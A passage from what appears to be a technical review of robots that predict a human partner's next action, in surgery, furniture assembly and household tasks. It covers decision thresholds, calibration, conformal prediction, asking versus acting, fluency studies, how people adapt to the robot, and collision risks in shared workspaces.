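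An error of half a minute, as in the gallbladder results, would do little harm during the long ultrasound stage of cataract surgery, but it is several times longer than the surgeon uses the lens injector. However, cataract surgeons work in nearly the same order every time, so a program that tracks the current step could probably predict the next instrument more reliably than the Munich system can.

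Kim and colleagues' own work shows how prediction horizons get shorter with shorter tasks. They used 27 recordings of people practising stitches on artificial blood vessels, and set the horizon at 25 seconds. Their network predicts the next step and when it will begin, with an average timing error of about 0.08, or about five seconds if the unit is minutes, as in the earlier work. Training the network to recognise phases and steps together improved its step recognition but did not reduce the timing error.

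### Signs that the surgeon is about to ask

A human nurse also watches the surgeon, who may turn their head or hold out a hand before asking for an instrument. *Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room* tested whether a program could use these signs. Twelve engineering students each played the surgeon in five mock operations, opening and closing an abdomen and asking a human nurse for about 14 instruments each time. An armband measured their muscle activity and movement, a headset measured their brain signals and head movement, and a depth camera recorded their posture and sound.

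The researchers marked 846 requests, each running from the first sign, such as a turn of the head, to the last, such as the end of the spoken command. A typical request lasted two seconds. The program's F1 score for telling requests from ordinary work was 0.80 using only the first 0.6 seconds and 0.90 using the whole request. Head movement, sound and arm movement were the most informative signals, and none of the ten best features came from brain activity.

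The program detects only that the surgeon wants an instrument, not which one. It was also given recordings already divided into requests and ordinary work, which a live system would not have. As with detecting the start of a reach, the extra 1.4 seconds is too short for a robot arm to fetch an instrument, but the earlier signal could be used to time when the arm holds out one it has already picked up.

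### Robots that predict and robots that wait

Many robotic scrub nurses don't predict at all. The robot arm in *RoboNurse-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) waits until the surgeon names an instrument and holds out a hand. The program then finds the instrument and the hand in the camera image, and a language model adapted to control robots generates the movement. The system's speech recogniser was 99.5% accurate on commands about instruments.

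Li and colleagues trained a robot on 648 demonstrations with six similar-looking instruments. On a test bench, it handed over the right one every time when the receiving hand lay still on the table, and 95% of the time when the hand moved during the handover. Before this training, it succeeded only 30% of the time. A robot needs to recognise, grip and deliver instruments whether or not it predicts the surgeon's next request, but these skills don't shorten the wait after a request.

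*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a humanoid robot. The robot keeps one list of what the surgeon has done and may do next, based on speech and video, and another of its own tasks. It can prepare based on a prediction, for example by fetching an item, but it waits for evidence before doing tasks that depend on the surgeon's progress. For instance, it won't deliver gauze needed after disinfection until it has seen or heard that the disinfection is complete.

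In simulated operations, the robot completed six of seven runs that required it to deliver several objects in order. When the surgeon changed the order partway through, it succeeded in 13 of 16 runs, while a robot with a fixed script failed in all 16. A version that discarded its remaining plan and started again after each change succeeded in 11. These scores measure deliveries, and Jia and colleagues don't report how often the robot correctly predicted the surgeon's next action.

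### Moving the view before the surgeon asks

In keyhole surgery, an assistant holds the camera and has to guess where the surgeon wants to look. In *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict where on the tissue the surgeon will work next. The program crops and enlarges the camera picture to centre that spot on a second screen, leaving the original view on the first.

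They labeled the training videos without experts by finding where the instrument tips later touched the tissue, then tracing each spot back through the earlier frames while allowing for soft tissue stretching and shifting. On 141 test images, these labels matched senior surgeons' choices about as closely as medical students did after watching the surrounding clip.

The predictions matched the surgeon's gaze closely but did not consistently come before it. Their typical delay relative to the surgeon's gaze was within 0.04 seconds of zero, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the assistant's gaze. The program was better at anticipating camera movements. In recordings of hysterectomies, the camera moved toward the spot predicted just beforehand 95% of the time. A simpler method that followed the instruments did about as well at that moment but much worse a few seconds earlier.

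Unlike the scrub-nurse robots described here, this system has been tested in real operations. Five surgeons removed 24 gallbladders in 12 matched pairs, using the adjusted view for one operation in each pair. With the adjusted view, the surgeons gave the assistant about three fewer spoken instructions while exposing the duct and artery, and about two fewer while separating the gallbladder from the liver. They also rated their workload lower, and measurements of their pupils and brain activity also suggested a lower workload. The surgeons knew when they had the adjusted view, which could have influenced their ratings. The assistants were all novices, so a surgeon with an experienced assistant would probably benefit less.

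## Deciding whether to act, wait or ask

About 77% of the Munich system's predictions were right. Whether that accuracy justifies holding out an instrument depends on how much a correct prediction helps and how much harm a wrong one does.

### The threshold for acting

Take the person building a table, who has just spun in a leg. The robot needs 8 seconds to fetch something from across the room. If it brings the right part before the person asks, the person saves 8 seconds. If it brings the wrong one, it has to go back, and the person waits 16 seconds instead of 8. Call the benefit of right help B and the cost of wrong help C, and count waiting for a request as zero. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting is worth

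pB − (1 − p)C

on average, which is more than zero when

p > C / (B + C).

Here B and C are both 8 seconds, so the robot should act when p is above 0.5. If a mistake loses nine times as much as a success gains, as it might with a wrong instrument in surgery, the threshold rises to 0.9. The Munich system's average is above 0.5 but not above 0.9.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this reasoning to software that helps people schedule meetings. The calculation assigns a value to acting and to not acting, both when the user has the inferred goal and when the user doesn't. B is the difference in value between acting and not acting when the user has the goal, and C is the difference when the user doesn't. If not acting would leave the person stuck, B is larger and the threshold for acting is lower.

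### What an average hides

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues' helper guessed 57% to 60% of furniture steps correctly. A helper that was 56% sure at every step could always act under the 0.5 threshold, for a small gain, and could never act under the 0.9 threshold. But confidence usually varies. Nearly everyone who picks up a leg aligns it next, while people who have screwed one in do different things. A helper that is 95% sure on four steps out of ten and 30% sure on the other six also averages 56%. The table shows the total value over the ten steps when correct help is worth 1.

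| What the helper does | A mistake costs 1 | A mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at every step | +1.2 | −34 |
| Acts only above the threshold | +3.6 | +2.0 |

The selective helper acts on the same four steps in both columns. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues don't report how confidence varied from step to step, so we can't tell from their scores how many steps would pass a threshold of 0.9.

Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, measured how accuracy changes when a system acts only on its more confident predictions. They are developing a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. Their network used two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data from recordings of people in kitchens, ending half a second before the next action, to predict which of 21 classes of action, such as "pour" or "cut", would come next. It was right 40% of the time. Among the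 more confident half of its predictions, about 65% were right, which implies about 15% for the rest. Among the most confident quarter, almost 80% were right.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.9 to predictions that are right only 60% of the time, and a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. By the program's estimate, the harm and good of acting balance out on average, but each action actually does an average net harm of 9 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 3 times the good of a right one. A program whose probabilities are too low will sometimes fail to act when acting would help on average.

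Gaus and colleagues' network initially had a calibration error of 0.40, nearly all from overconfidence. They reduced this to 0.04 by replacing each confidence level with the share of predictions at that level that were correct in held-out recordings. Accuracy stayed at about 40%. They then replayed recordings through a rule that acts only when confidence is above a threshold. For this test they used a simpler correction that rescales the network's scores. At a threshold of 0.5, the correction raised the share of correct predictions among those acted on from 62% to 80%. (They call this a 47% relative improvement, but it is 29%.) Much of the gain came from acting less than half as often.

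They also prove that if the stated confidence is off by at most ε among predictions above the threshold, the share of right actions is at least the threshold minus ε. The average calibration error across all predictions doesn't determine ε. If a program acts on a quarter of its predictions, an average error of 0.04 could come entirely from that quarter, where the average error would be 0.16.

Calibration on recordings can also fail once the robot starts to act. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) tested two programs that predict which household objects a person will move next. Both had F1 scores above 0.6 on recordings, but the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002 in a simulation where a language model played the resident and could accept, undo or redirect the robot's moves. With the second program, the resident had to take about 160 extra actions for every 100 they would have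 taken alone, because each wrong move created a situation unlike the recordings, which led to more wrong moves.

Patel and Chernova's program, GAP, estimates how often the resident leaves objects where the robot put them, and temporarily avoids repeating a move the resident has just undone. It reduced the resident's actions by 18%. When it prepared for an activity the resident hadn't yet begun, 53% of its moves were right, compared with 62% when it helped with the current activity. If undoing a wrong move takes as much effort as a right move saves, a 53% success rate gives the resident little net benefit. A small 2024 language model simulated the resident, and real people may be more or less tolerant of misplaced objects.

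### Sets of candidate actions

*Conformal prediction* turns a program's scores into a set of candidate actions that contains the true one at a rate chosen in advance. It works even if the scores are badly calibrated. With invented numbers, it goes as follows:

1. Run the program on labelled steps that it wasn't trained on, and note the probability it gave to the true action each time. Say there are nine: 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05.
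2. Choose a rate, such as 80%, and multiply it by one more than the number of steps: 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth-highest probability, 0.30, is the cutoff.
3. At each new step, put every action with a probability of at least 0.30 in the set.

After someone picks up a leg, the set of predicted next actions might contain only "align", with a probability of 0.95. After they screw the leg in, the set might contain picking up the next leg, at 0.55, and picking up the hex key for tightening, at 0.35.

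*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this works. If the new step comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability predicted for its true action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the top eight. That rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine steps, the rate for a particular set typically differs from 80% by about 12 points.

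Conformal prediction gives a set of possible actions, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it doesn't determine how someone should best use that set. Acting usually requires a single option, so *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) proposes that a person choose one from the set.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a rule for robots. A language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. If the conformal set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose. The robots followed spoken instructions rather than anticipating a partner, but the method needs only a list of options with scores.

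| Task | Tasks completed without asking | Tasks completed with asking | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Tidying an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

The target for the sorting task was 75%, so the robot came very close. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but sometimes failed to carry the plan out. With GPT-3.5, an older model, the plans were still right 87% of the time, but the robot would have had to ask in 86% of trials. A weak predictor meets the target by asking more questions, and a surgeon would soon tire of such frequent questions from a nurse.

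For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability that the program gave to any true step in each one. Otherwise errors would accumulate from step to step, as they do in recognition. This method needs a whole recording for each calibration example. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, but IKEA ASM has only about 90 recordings per type of furniture.

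The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same source as the calibration examples, that the person answers correctly, that the model has an accurate description of the scene, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. The first assumption is harder to meet when a robot anticipates a partner's actions. The next partner may have different habits, and anyone may work differently because the robot is there.

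The guarantee also covers all steps together, not specifically those on which the robot acts alone. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) makes this point about one-member sets. Suppose half of the sets have one member and are right 65% of the time, while the other half have several members and contain the true action 95% of the time. The overall rate is 80%, as promised, but the robot is wrong on 35% of the steps where it doesn't ask. Anyone applying a threshold of 0.9 should therefore measure the accuracy of one-member sets separately. This matters more with methods such as *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), which produces one-member sets more often, so the robot acts without asking on more steps.

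### The price of a question

If a question costs Q and always brings the right answer in time, asking is worth B − Q. That beats acting on the prediction when

Q < (1 − p)(B + C).

In the table example, where B and C are 8 seconds and a question takes 3 seconds of the person's time, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 81% sure. If C were 72 seconds, that threshold would rise to 96%. As long as a question takes less time than the help saves, the robot should either act or ask, and never wait.

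He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a robot to make this choice over several simulated days in a household. It can ask what the person is trying to achieve or which particular task needs doing, up to a limited number of questions. They score it by

accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

The score here is accuracy divided by one plus the share of steps at which the robot asks a question. A robot that never asks and is right half the time scores 0.50. If it asks at 40% of steps and reaches 80% accuracy, it scores 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57. If it asks at every step and reaches 95%, it scores 0.475, less than if it never asked. He and colleagues report that robots that could ask had higher accuracy and higher scores than those that always acted on their guess. However, simulated people gave the answers, and the score penalizes every question equally, whether the person is resting or has both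 hands full.

### Bringing a part early or late

A robot that knows which part comes next still has to choose when to bring it. *Probabilistic Human Action Prediction and Wait-sensitive Planning for Responsive Human-robot Collaboration* (Hawkins, Vo and colleagues, 2013) bases that choice on the expected penalty for making the person wait. The follow-up, *Modeling structured activity to support human-robot collaboration* (Hawkins, Bansal and colleagues), uses the square of the wait as the penalty, so one wait of 10 seconds counts for twice as much as two waits of 5 seconds combined. Bringing parts early also has a drawback, because the person's workspace holds only three bins and an unneeded one takes up a place.

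A simpler cost shows how the two sides balance. Let each second the person waits cost L, and each second a part lies unused cost E. The part should then arrive when the probability that the person already needs it reaches

E / (E + L),

which has the same form as the threshold for acting. If the person's time is worth nine times as much as the space, that probability is 10%. Suppose the ultrasound stage of a cataract operation lasts 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds and a bell-shaped spread. The next handpiece should be ready after about 74 seconds, so a robot that takes 8 seconds to fetch it should set off after 66.

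Hawkins and colleagues tested their planner on a person building one of two toys from bins of parts. With the toy uncertain, the robot usually began by bringing the second bin for each. In simulation, when the robot correctly treated its hand tracker as reliable, it committed to one toy after a single reach and the person hardly waited. When it treated an unreliable tracker as reliable, it sometimes brought two wrong bins in a row. This harm from overconfidence didn't appear in the tests with a real robot, which had only three trials per condition. With a miscalibrated tracker, people in those tests waited 12 to 21 seconds in total when the robot treated the tracker as reliable and 17 to 27 seconds when it didn't.

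Waiting also gives the robot more evidence. Suppose the robot is 60% sure of its partner's next action, and that correct help saves 8 seconds (B) while wrong help loses 8 seconds (C). Acting now is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.6 seconds. If watching the partner's hand for two more seconds would make the robot 80% sure, correct help would then save only 6 seconds, but acting would be worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 seconds, so the robot should wait.

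Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2017), in *Anticipatory action selection for human–robot table tennis*, studied whether to act or wait when time is very short. Their robot often has less than 0.3 seconds to play a stroke after the opponent hits the ball, so it has to start before the hit. As the opponent's arm moves, the program repeatedly compares committing to a forehand, backhand or middle stroke with waiting for one more observation. In a simulation with recorded human strokes, this substantially improved the robot's play.

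### Planning when the goal is hidden

Many robots pick the person's most likely goal and act as if it were certain. Giacomuzzo and colleagues' chair-building robot, for example, assumes the person's goal is the object their hand is most likely heading for, and stays idle until it detects what the person is doing. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* argues against this approach because a robot often can't infer the exact goal in real time.

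The alternative is to treat the partner's goal as hidden and consider every possible goal when choosing an action. The general form of this problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, and hindsight optimization is a shortcut for solving it. For each possible goal, the planner calculates an action's result as if the robot were about to learn the goal. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the goals the robot believes are more likely. This favours actions that help under several goals, such as fetching a part that both toys need. But because the method assumes that the uncertainty will soon vanish, it assigns no value to reducing it.

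A full POMDP planner accounts for what the robot could learn before its next decision. Suppose the person is equally likely to be building either of two toys, and a correct delivery saves 8 seconds while a wrong one loses 8 seconds. Bringing a part for one toy then saves no time on average. The robot could instead do a job that both toys share, as Ghose and colleagues' cooking robot did with recipes. Even if the shared job saves no time, the person's next reach might raise the robot's confidence to 90%, and the next delivery would then save an average of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4 seconds.

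Planning problems of this kind quickly become too large to solve exactly. In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) include the worker's motivation and aggression in the hidden state, along with the assigned task, both partners' activities and the distance between them. Their formula would give 36 million states if the two variables that describe each task and activity had ten values each.

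A planner also needs a model of how the person will respond to it. In *Anticipatory Planning for Human-Robot Teams*, Koppula, Jain and Saxena compared such models. One assumes that people repeat what they did in recordings, another that they usually take the best joint action, and a third mixes the two. Planning with the mixed model saved 36.5% of the time needed for tasks such as following a recipe, compared with 13.8% with no explicit model of the person. The oblivious partner in the furniture tests corresponds to the first model.

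### Help that tolerates mistakes

The robot can also choose a form of help that does less harm when the prediction is wrong. Hui and Boutilier (2006) designed a help system for text editing that compares the expected value of each kind of help with that of giving no help.

The table does the same for the person who has just spun in a leg. The robot assigns a probability of 0.55 to the next leg, 0.35 to the hex key and 0.10 to something else. In the last column the robot is more certain, with 0.95 for the next leg and 0.04 for the key. All the figures are invented, and those other than the probabilities are the seconds the person loses.

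| What the robot does | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss, unsure | Average loss, sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a request | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Brings the likeliest item | 0 | 16 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Moves halfway to the likeliest item | 4 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Shines a light on the likeliest item, for the person to fetch | 5 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Lays out the two likeliest items | 1 | 18 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
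| Asks early enough to fetch in time | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the robot is unsure, laying out both items is best, and asking is nearly as good. Laying out both requires time for two trips and space for both items, as with Hawkins and colleagues' bins. When the robot is sure, it should bring the leg. Moving halfway and shining a light are never the best choice here, but they are better than waiting at much lower probabilities, 0.33 and 0.25, because a mistake adds only a second or two compared with doing nothing. They suit a robot that has room for only one item and a partner who can't answer questions.

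If bringing the wrong item added 72 seconds to the usual wait, for example because a dropped instrument had to be replaced, a robot that was 95% sure would lose 4 seconds on average by bringing the most likely item, while asking would take 3 seconds. In cataract surgery, the robot could ask during the long ultrasound stage, when the surgeon has time to answer before needing the next instrument.

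## How people respond to a robot that anticipates them

Researchers have timed people working with robots that anticipate their actions, which provides real measurements in place of the invented times in that example. They have also asked people how the collaboration felt, and the answers don't always agree with the timings.

### What fluency is and how to measure it

Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, defines *fluency* as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" between members of a well-synchronized team. A team can be fast without being fluent, for example if the person rushes to make up for time spent waiting. Hoffman measures fluency with four timings, each as a share of the total task time:

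- *Human idle time* is the time the person spends waiting.
- *Robot idle time* is the time the robot spends waiting.
- *Concurrent activity* is the time both spend working.
- *Functional delay* is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's. It is negative when the actions overlap.

Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to screw in a table leg and a robot takes 8 seconds to fetch the next one. A reactive robot sets off once the leg is attached, and an anticipating robot sets off 6 seconds earlier.

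| | Reactive robot | Anticipating robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time per leg | 18 s | 12 s |
| Human idle time | 44% | 17% |
| Robot idle time | 56% | 33% |
| Concurrent activity | 0% | 50% |
| Functional delay | 0% | −50% |

Hoffman also wrote a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "The robot was trustworthy". The full version has up to 27 statements and the short one has eight. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) noted that Hoffman had tested the questionnaire's reliability and validity, but not whether its statements group together as the scale assumes (its factor structure).

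The timings predict people's ratings poorly. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, showed online participants videos of a person and a real robot sharing a task. Each set of three videos varied the timing in a different way, and about 50 people rated each set. Most ratings barely changed. The clearest effect was that people found the team more fluent when the partners worked at the same time more often and were both idle less often. The evidence that functional delay mattered was weak, but the delay varied only from 7.7% to −5.0% of the task, far less than in the example above, and watching someone else wait is less annoying than waiting yourself.

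### Predicting compared with reacting

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot should predict a person's goal or wait until the person reaches it (*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*). In an online game, 196 people each moved a cartoon figure between five or six jobs. Some jobs needed only the person or the robot, while others needed both there at once, and the two couldn't communicate.

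Every participant played 15 layouts with each of three robots. The fixed robot made a plan at the start and changed it only when the plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a job. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving. For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the job they had clicked on, and for the other half it inferred the job from the figure's path. The table compares each robot with the reactive one. The ratings use a seven-point scale and cover fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness.

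| Robot | Time per layout | Average rating | How often both partners went for the same one-person job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 s slower | 0.72 lower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | – | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferring the goal | 0.47 s faster | 0.91 higher | 8.6% |
| Predictive, knowing the goal | 0.69 s faster | 1.44 higher | 1.5% |

The robot that had to infer the goal was wrong 27% of the time on average, and up to 41% in some layouts. These errors erased a third to a half of the time that perfect knowledge saved. The loss was probably small because the robot kept updating its inference and could change direction at once. A robot that has already picked up the wrong part can't recover as quickly.

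The size of the gain depends on the design of the game. Liu and colleagues chose layouts in which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently, some favouring the reactive robot and others the predictive one. The clock stopped while people decided what to do next. The program also animated the figure's path, so people couldn't hesitate or change direction halfway, as they do when they reach for something.

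### Predicting compared with a fixed routine

Höllerich ran a test with a real robot arm. The 24 participants, with an average age of 24, sat opposite the arm and repeatedly built and dismantled a structure of toy blocks with it. They wore a headset that displayed the robot's next move. Each person worked with three versions of the robot for about ten minutes each, in random order:

- The *fixed* robot built from the person's right to left, layer by layer, and preferred blocks near its own base.
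- The *adaptive* robot predicted the person's next action and chose the action the person was least likely to take.
- The *adversarial* robot made the same prediction and took the action the person was most likely to want.

Participants rated the adversarial robot 0.6 points less fluent than the fixed one on a five-point scale, and all but three ranked it last. They also worked significantly more slowly with it, so the predictions must have been accurate enough to get in their way. But participants didn't rate the adaptive robot more fluent than the fixed one.

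The fixed robot was a strong baseline. Its routine came from research on how people usually assemble things, and it started on the side that most people leave until later. It was also easy to learn, so participants could arrange their own work around it. The adaptive robot changed its behavior as it learned, and three people described it as a bit random at first. Höllerich adds that the action a person is least likely to take is not necessarily the most helpful one for the robot to take.

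This result suggests that the measured benefit of prediction depends on the robot used for comparison. Liu and colleagues' fixed robot was easy to outperform because it followed a plan that the person hadn't seen and might not follow. Höllerich's fixed robot had a sensible routine and displayed its next move, which made it hard to outperform. A factory that can choose a good division of labour in advance may gain little from predicting each worker's next step.

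Höllerich also found no significant relationship between how quickly a team worked and how fluent the person rated it. The test covered all four timings except functional delay. Only human idle time was related to any statement in the short questionnaire, and people who waited more rated the robot's contribution as slightly more important. Frustration was more closely related to fluency, with a correlation of −0.54. On average, participants also felt that even the fixed robot's performance got worse over time, although its program never changed.

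### Help without a stated prediction

A robot can also learn to help without explicitly predicting the person's next action. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a general-purpose vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. They trained it on demonstrations in which one person did the assembly while another steered the robot by remote control. Any prediction is implicit in the movements. For example, the robot might pick up a screwdriver before the person needs it, while they are still positioning a part.

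This method's model plans 16 small movements at once, and the robot carries out the first few before planning again. In the demonstrations, some sequences of 16 movements begin while the robot is waiting, before the person has signalled that they are ready, and continue into the next handover, so the model learns to start some handovers too early. During five minutes opposite someone who sat still, a robot that carried out 12 movements before replanning made an average of seven premature moves.

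Replanning after only four movements mostly prevents these false starts but makes the robot hesitant. Xu and colleagues' alternative generates several plans, favours those that keep the arm near its usual waiting places, and gently pulls the arm back towards those places. With this correction, the robot that replans after 12 movements made no false starts in the same test, although they ran only two trials of each version. The correction slowed the robot's reaction to an outstretched hand from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

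Sixteen people aged 19 to 55 then assembled a radio with both the four-movement robot and the corrected 12-movement one. The 12-movement robot was significantly faster and had fewer failures that required a reset. It also made more mistakes, such as having to grip a part again, and bumped people's hands an average of 0.5 times per assembly, compared with 0.06 for the four-movement robot. Eleven of the 16 preferred the 12-movement robot, mostly because it was smoother and faster, and the other five thought the slower robot was more accurate. The questionnaires on workload, usability and fluency showed no significant differences.

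None of these three experiments compared working with the robot to working alone. They show which kind of helper is better, but if the robot is slow, working with even the better kind could take longer than one skilled person working alone.

### When the prediction is wrong

The time lost to a wrong prediction depends on how far the robot has already acted on it. In Liu and colleagues' game, an error wasted a fraction of a second. Xu and colleagues' participants mostly preferred the robot that made more mistakes, because it recovered quickly. A robot can also limit the loss by weighing all of a person's possible goals. In *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, a study with 28 people, participants spent less time idle when the robot did this than when it picked one goal and acted on it.

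There is less evidence on trust. In Liu and colleagues' survey, trust ratings rose with prediction about as much as the other ratings did. Across all the ratings, the robot that sometimes guessed wrong scored 0.36 points below the one that knew the goal, but well above the reactive robot. People's preference for the predictive robots also grew over the 45 rounds, so occasional errors don't seem to have put them off.

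Höllerich found no significant difference in trust between the three versions, even though one kept taking the blocks people wanted. One possible reason is that every version kept building the structure correctly. Another is that the trust questions were the least reliable part of the questionnaire in this study, with a reliability score of 0.69, compared with 0.85 for the short fluency scale.

People gave all of these ratings after a whole session with a robot, so the ratings can't show how far trust falls after a single mistake or how many correct predictions it takes to restore it. Hoffman and colleagues describe a model in which trust changes as the person watches the robot succeed or fail at actions of different risk. Researchers could use such a model to study recovery by placing mistakes at known points in the task and asking participants about their trust after each one. The stakes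 would have to be realistic, because losing half a second in a game is very different from receiving the wrong instrument during an operation.

### Following the robot's guess

A wrong guess can also change what the person does. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, with 99 people choosing between three bins of unfamiliar sweets. An eye tracker followed each person's gaze, and a program used it to predict their choice, giving more weight to recent glances. After five seconds, the robot arm moved towards the predicted favourite or least favourite, or stayed still. The person then pressed a button to choose, and the robot brought that bin.

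The researchers took care not to influence people's choices. They advertised the study as a handover game, let people keep the sweets they chose, and didn't ask for reasons until the end. Each person saw the anticipatory movement only once, after two rounds without it.

When the robot moved towards people's predicted favourite bin, 42% chose it, compared with 33% when the robot stayed still. The nine-point difference was not significant, and neither was the effect of moving towards the least favourite. With only 33 people in each group, a rough calculation puts the true effect of moving towards the favourite between a 14-point decrease and a 32-point increase in the share of people choosing it. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out a large effect.

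The gaze data suggest that a robot's wrong guess interrupts people's decisions. When the robot stayed still, the program's prediction of each person's first choice became steadily more accurate as the choice approached. When the robot moved towards the person's least favourite bin, accuracy fell sharply and recovered only near the end, as if people had started deciding again.

Participants described different reactions in their comments. One felt that the robot "wanted" the middle bin and so changed their own choice. Another briefly considered switching when the robot moved to the bin they wanted, but stayed with it, partly to make the robot's job easier. The robot also influenced some people who saw no anticipatory movement. They chose whichever bin the arm hadn't yet reached for, to see whether it could reach it.

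Robots can have a larger influence when they are programmed to change someone's mind. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which robots moved around a room to redirect people and succeeded with about two-thirds of the 15 participants. The influence weakened as people got used to the robots. A worker who sees the same robot every day might therefore follow its guesses less often than a first-time participant, though a worker who finds the guesses useful might follow them more often.

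Some people may also deliberately go along with a robot. *Initiative in Robot Assistance*, a study of who should decide when a robot helps, cites an experiment in which people were willing to give a robot control over planning because doing so was more efficient. The study's own results are consistent with that.

### What this does to the predictions

The people recorded in the IKEA ASM and CATARACTS datasets are not reacting to a robot that anticipates them. Once a robot starts helping, people may wait for it, avoid it, reach for different parts or accept what it offers. Hoffman and colleagues warn that inferences about people quickly become outdated for this reason. Some researchers therefore model the person as someone who watches the robot's recent actions, works out its strategy and sometimes adopts it.

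Retraining on recordings made with the robot doesn't fully solve the problem, because they mix what people wanted with how they responded to the help. Suppose that, after screwing in a leg, people would tighten it 60% of the time and pick up the next leg 40% of the time. The robot always holds out the hex key for tightening. If a quarter of those who wanted the next leg take the key instead, the recordings will show tightening in

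0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%

of cases. A program retrained on them will learn a probability of 0.7, and a calibration test on the same recordings will find nothing wrong. A robot with a threshold of 0.65 would then go on offering the key, although people want it only 60% of the time. This may not matter if people don't care about the order. It would matter more if a surgeon accepted a cystotome only because it was already there, when forceps would have suited the eye better.

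Some programs treat a lack of correction as agreement. In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) simulated an assistant that puts household objects away and learns from the person's corrections. The simulated person corrects every misplaced object, but a real person might leave a bowl on the wrong shelf because moving it isn't worth the effort, and the assistant would learn that the bowl belongs there.

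Höllerich saw a related error with real people. Some participants reached for distant blocks to speed up the work, and the adaptive robot wrongly inferred that they preferred those blocks and acted on this in later rounds. This probably hurt the robot's ratings, since eight of the 24 participants commented on whether it handled the blocks far from them.

In tests on the recorded sessions, Höllerich's program predicted the next action correctly 55% of the time, about 33 percentage points better than chance. These tests left out the sessions with the adversarial robot, in which people's behaviour had probably changed most. When Höllerich replayed the sessions in order and trained the program as it had trained during the study, accuracy was lower and stopped improving with more rounds. Höllerich attributes this to the program depending too heavily on its first few examples. The same thing would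 happen if people changed their habits as they got used to the robot, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

These experiments show that people adapt to a helper, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much this adaptation lowers prediction accuracy. The largest measured drop was in Patel and Chernova's household simulation, where a language model simulated the person and the robot's own wrong moves caused much of the drop.

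Xu and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because a helper is present in all of its training recordings. But a person controlled that helper and presumably made few bad guesses, so the recordings include little of how people react to a robot that is often wrong.

A robot could measure its influence on people's choices by withholding help at random, just as Newman and colleagues' robot stayed still for a third of the participants. If it withheld help on one step in ten, 1,000 steps would include about 100 unassisted choices. For a choice between two actions, that is enough to estimate how often people choose each one to within about ten percentage points. At roughly 15 steps per IKEA assembly, 1,000 steps would take about 67 assemblies, and far more if the robot needed a separate estimate for each step or each person.

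## What a wrong prediction can do in a shared workspace

In most experiments so far, a wrong prediction delayed someone by a few seconds, but it can also lead to injury. The robot may move into a space where the program predicted nobody would be, and hit or trap the person. It may also hand over the wrong part or tool, or the right one at the wrong moment, and the person may use it. A distance sensor can prevent the collision but not the bad handover, because a person has to come close to the robot to take a tool from it.

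### A collision in an assembly cell

Suppose a factory worker is building the small table while a robot brings the legs. The worker has just spun in the second leg. The program assigns a probability of 0.7 to "tighten leg", which would keep both hands at that corner, so the robot carries the third leg over the table top to the next corner. But the worker has dropped a screw and reaches across the table for it.

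| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The program predicts "tighten leg", and the worker reaches for the screw | A higher threshold for acting |
| The planner sends the arm over the table top because it predicts that the hands are elsewhere | A path that avoids the table top whatever the prediction |
| The arm blocks the camera's view of the worker's hand | A second sensor that plays no part in the predictions |
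| The arm keeps moving as the hand comes close | Separation monitoring |
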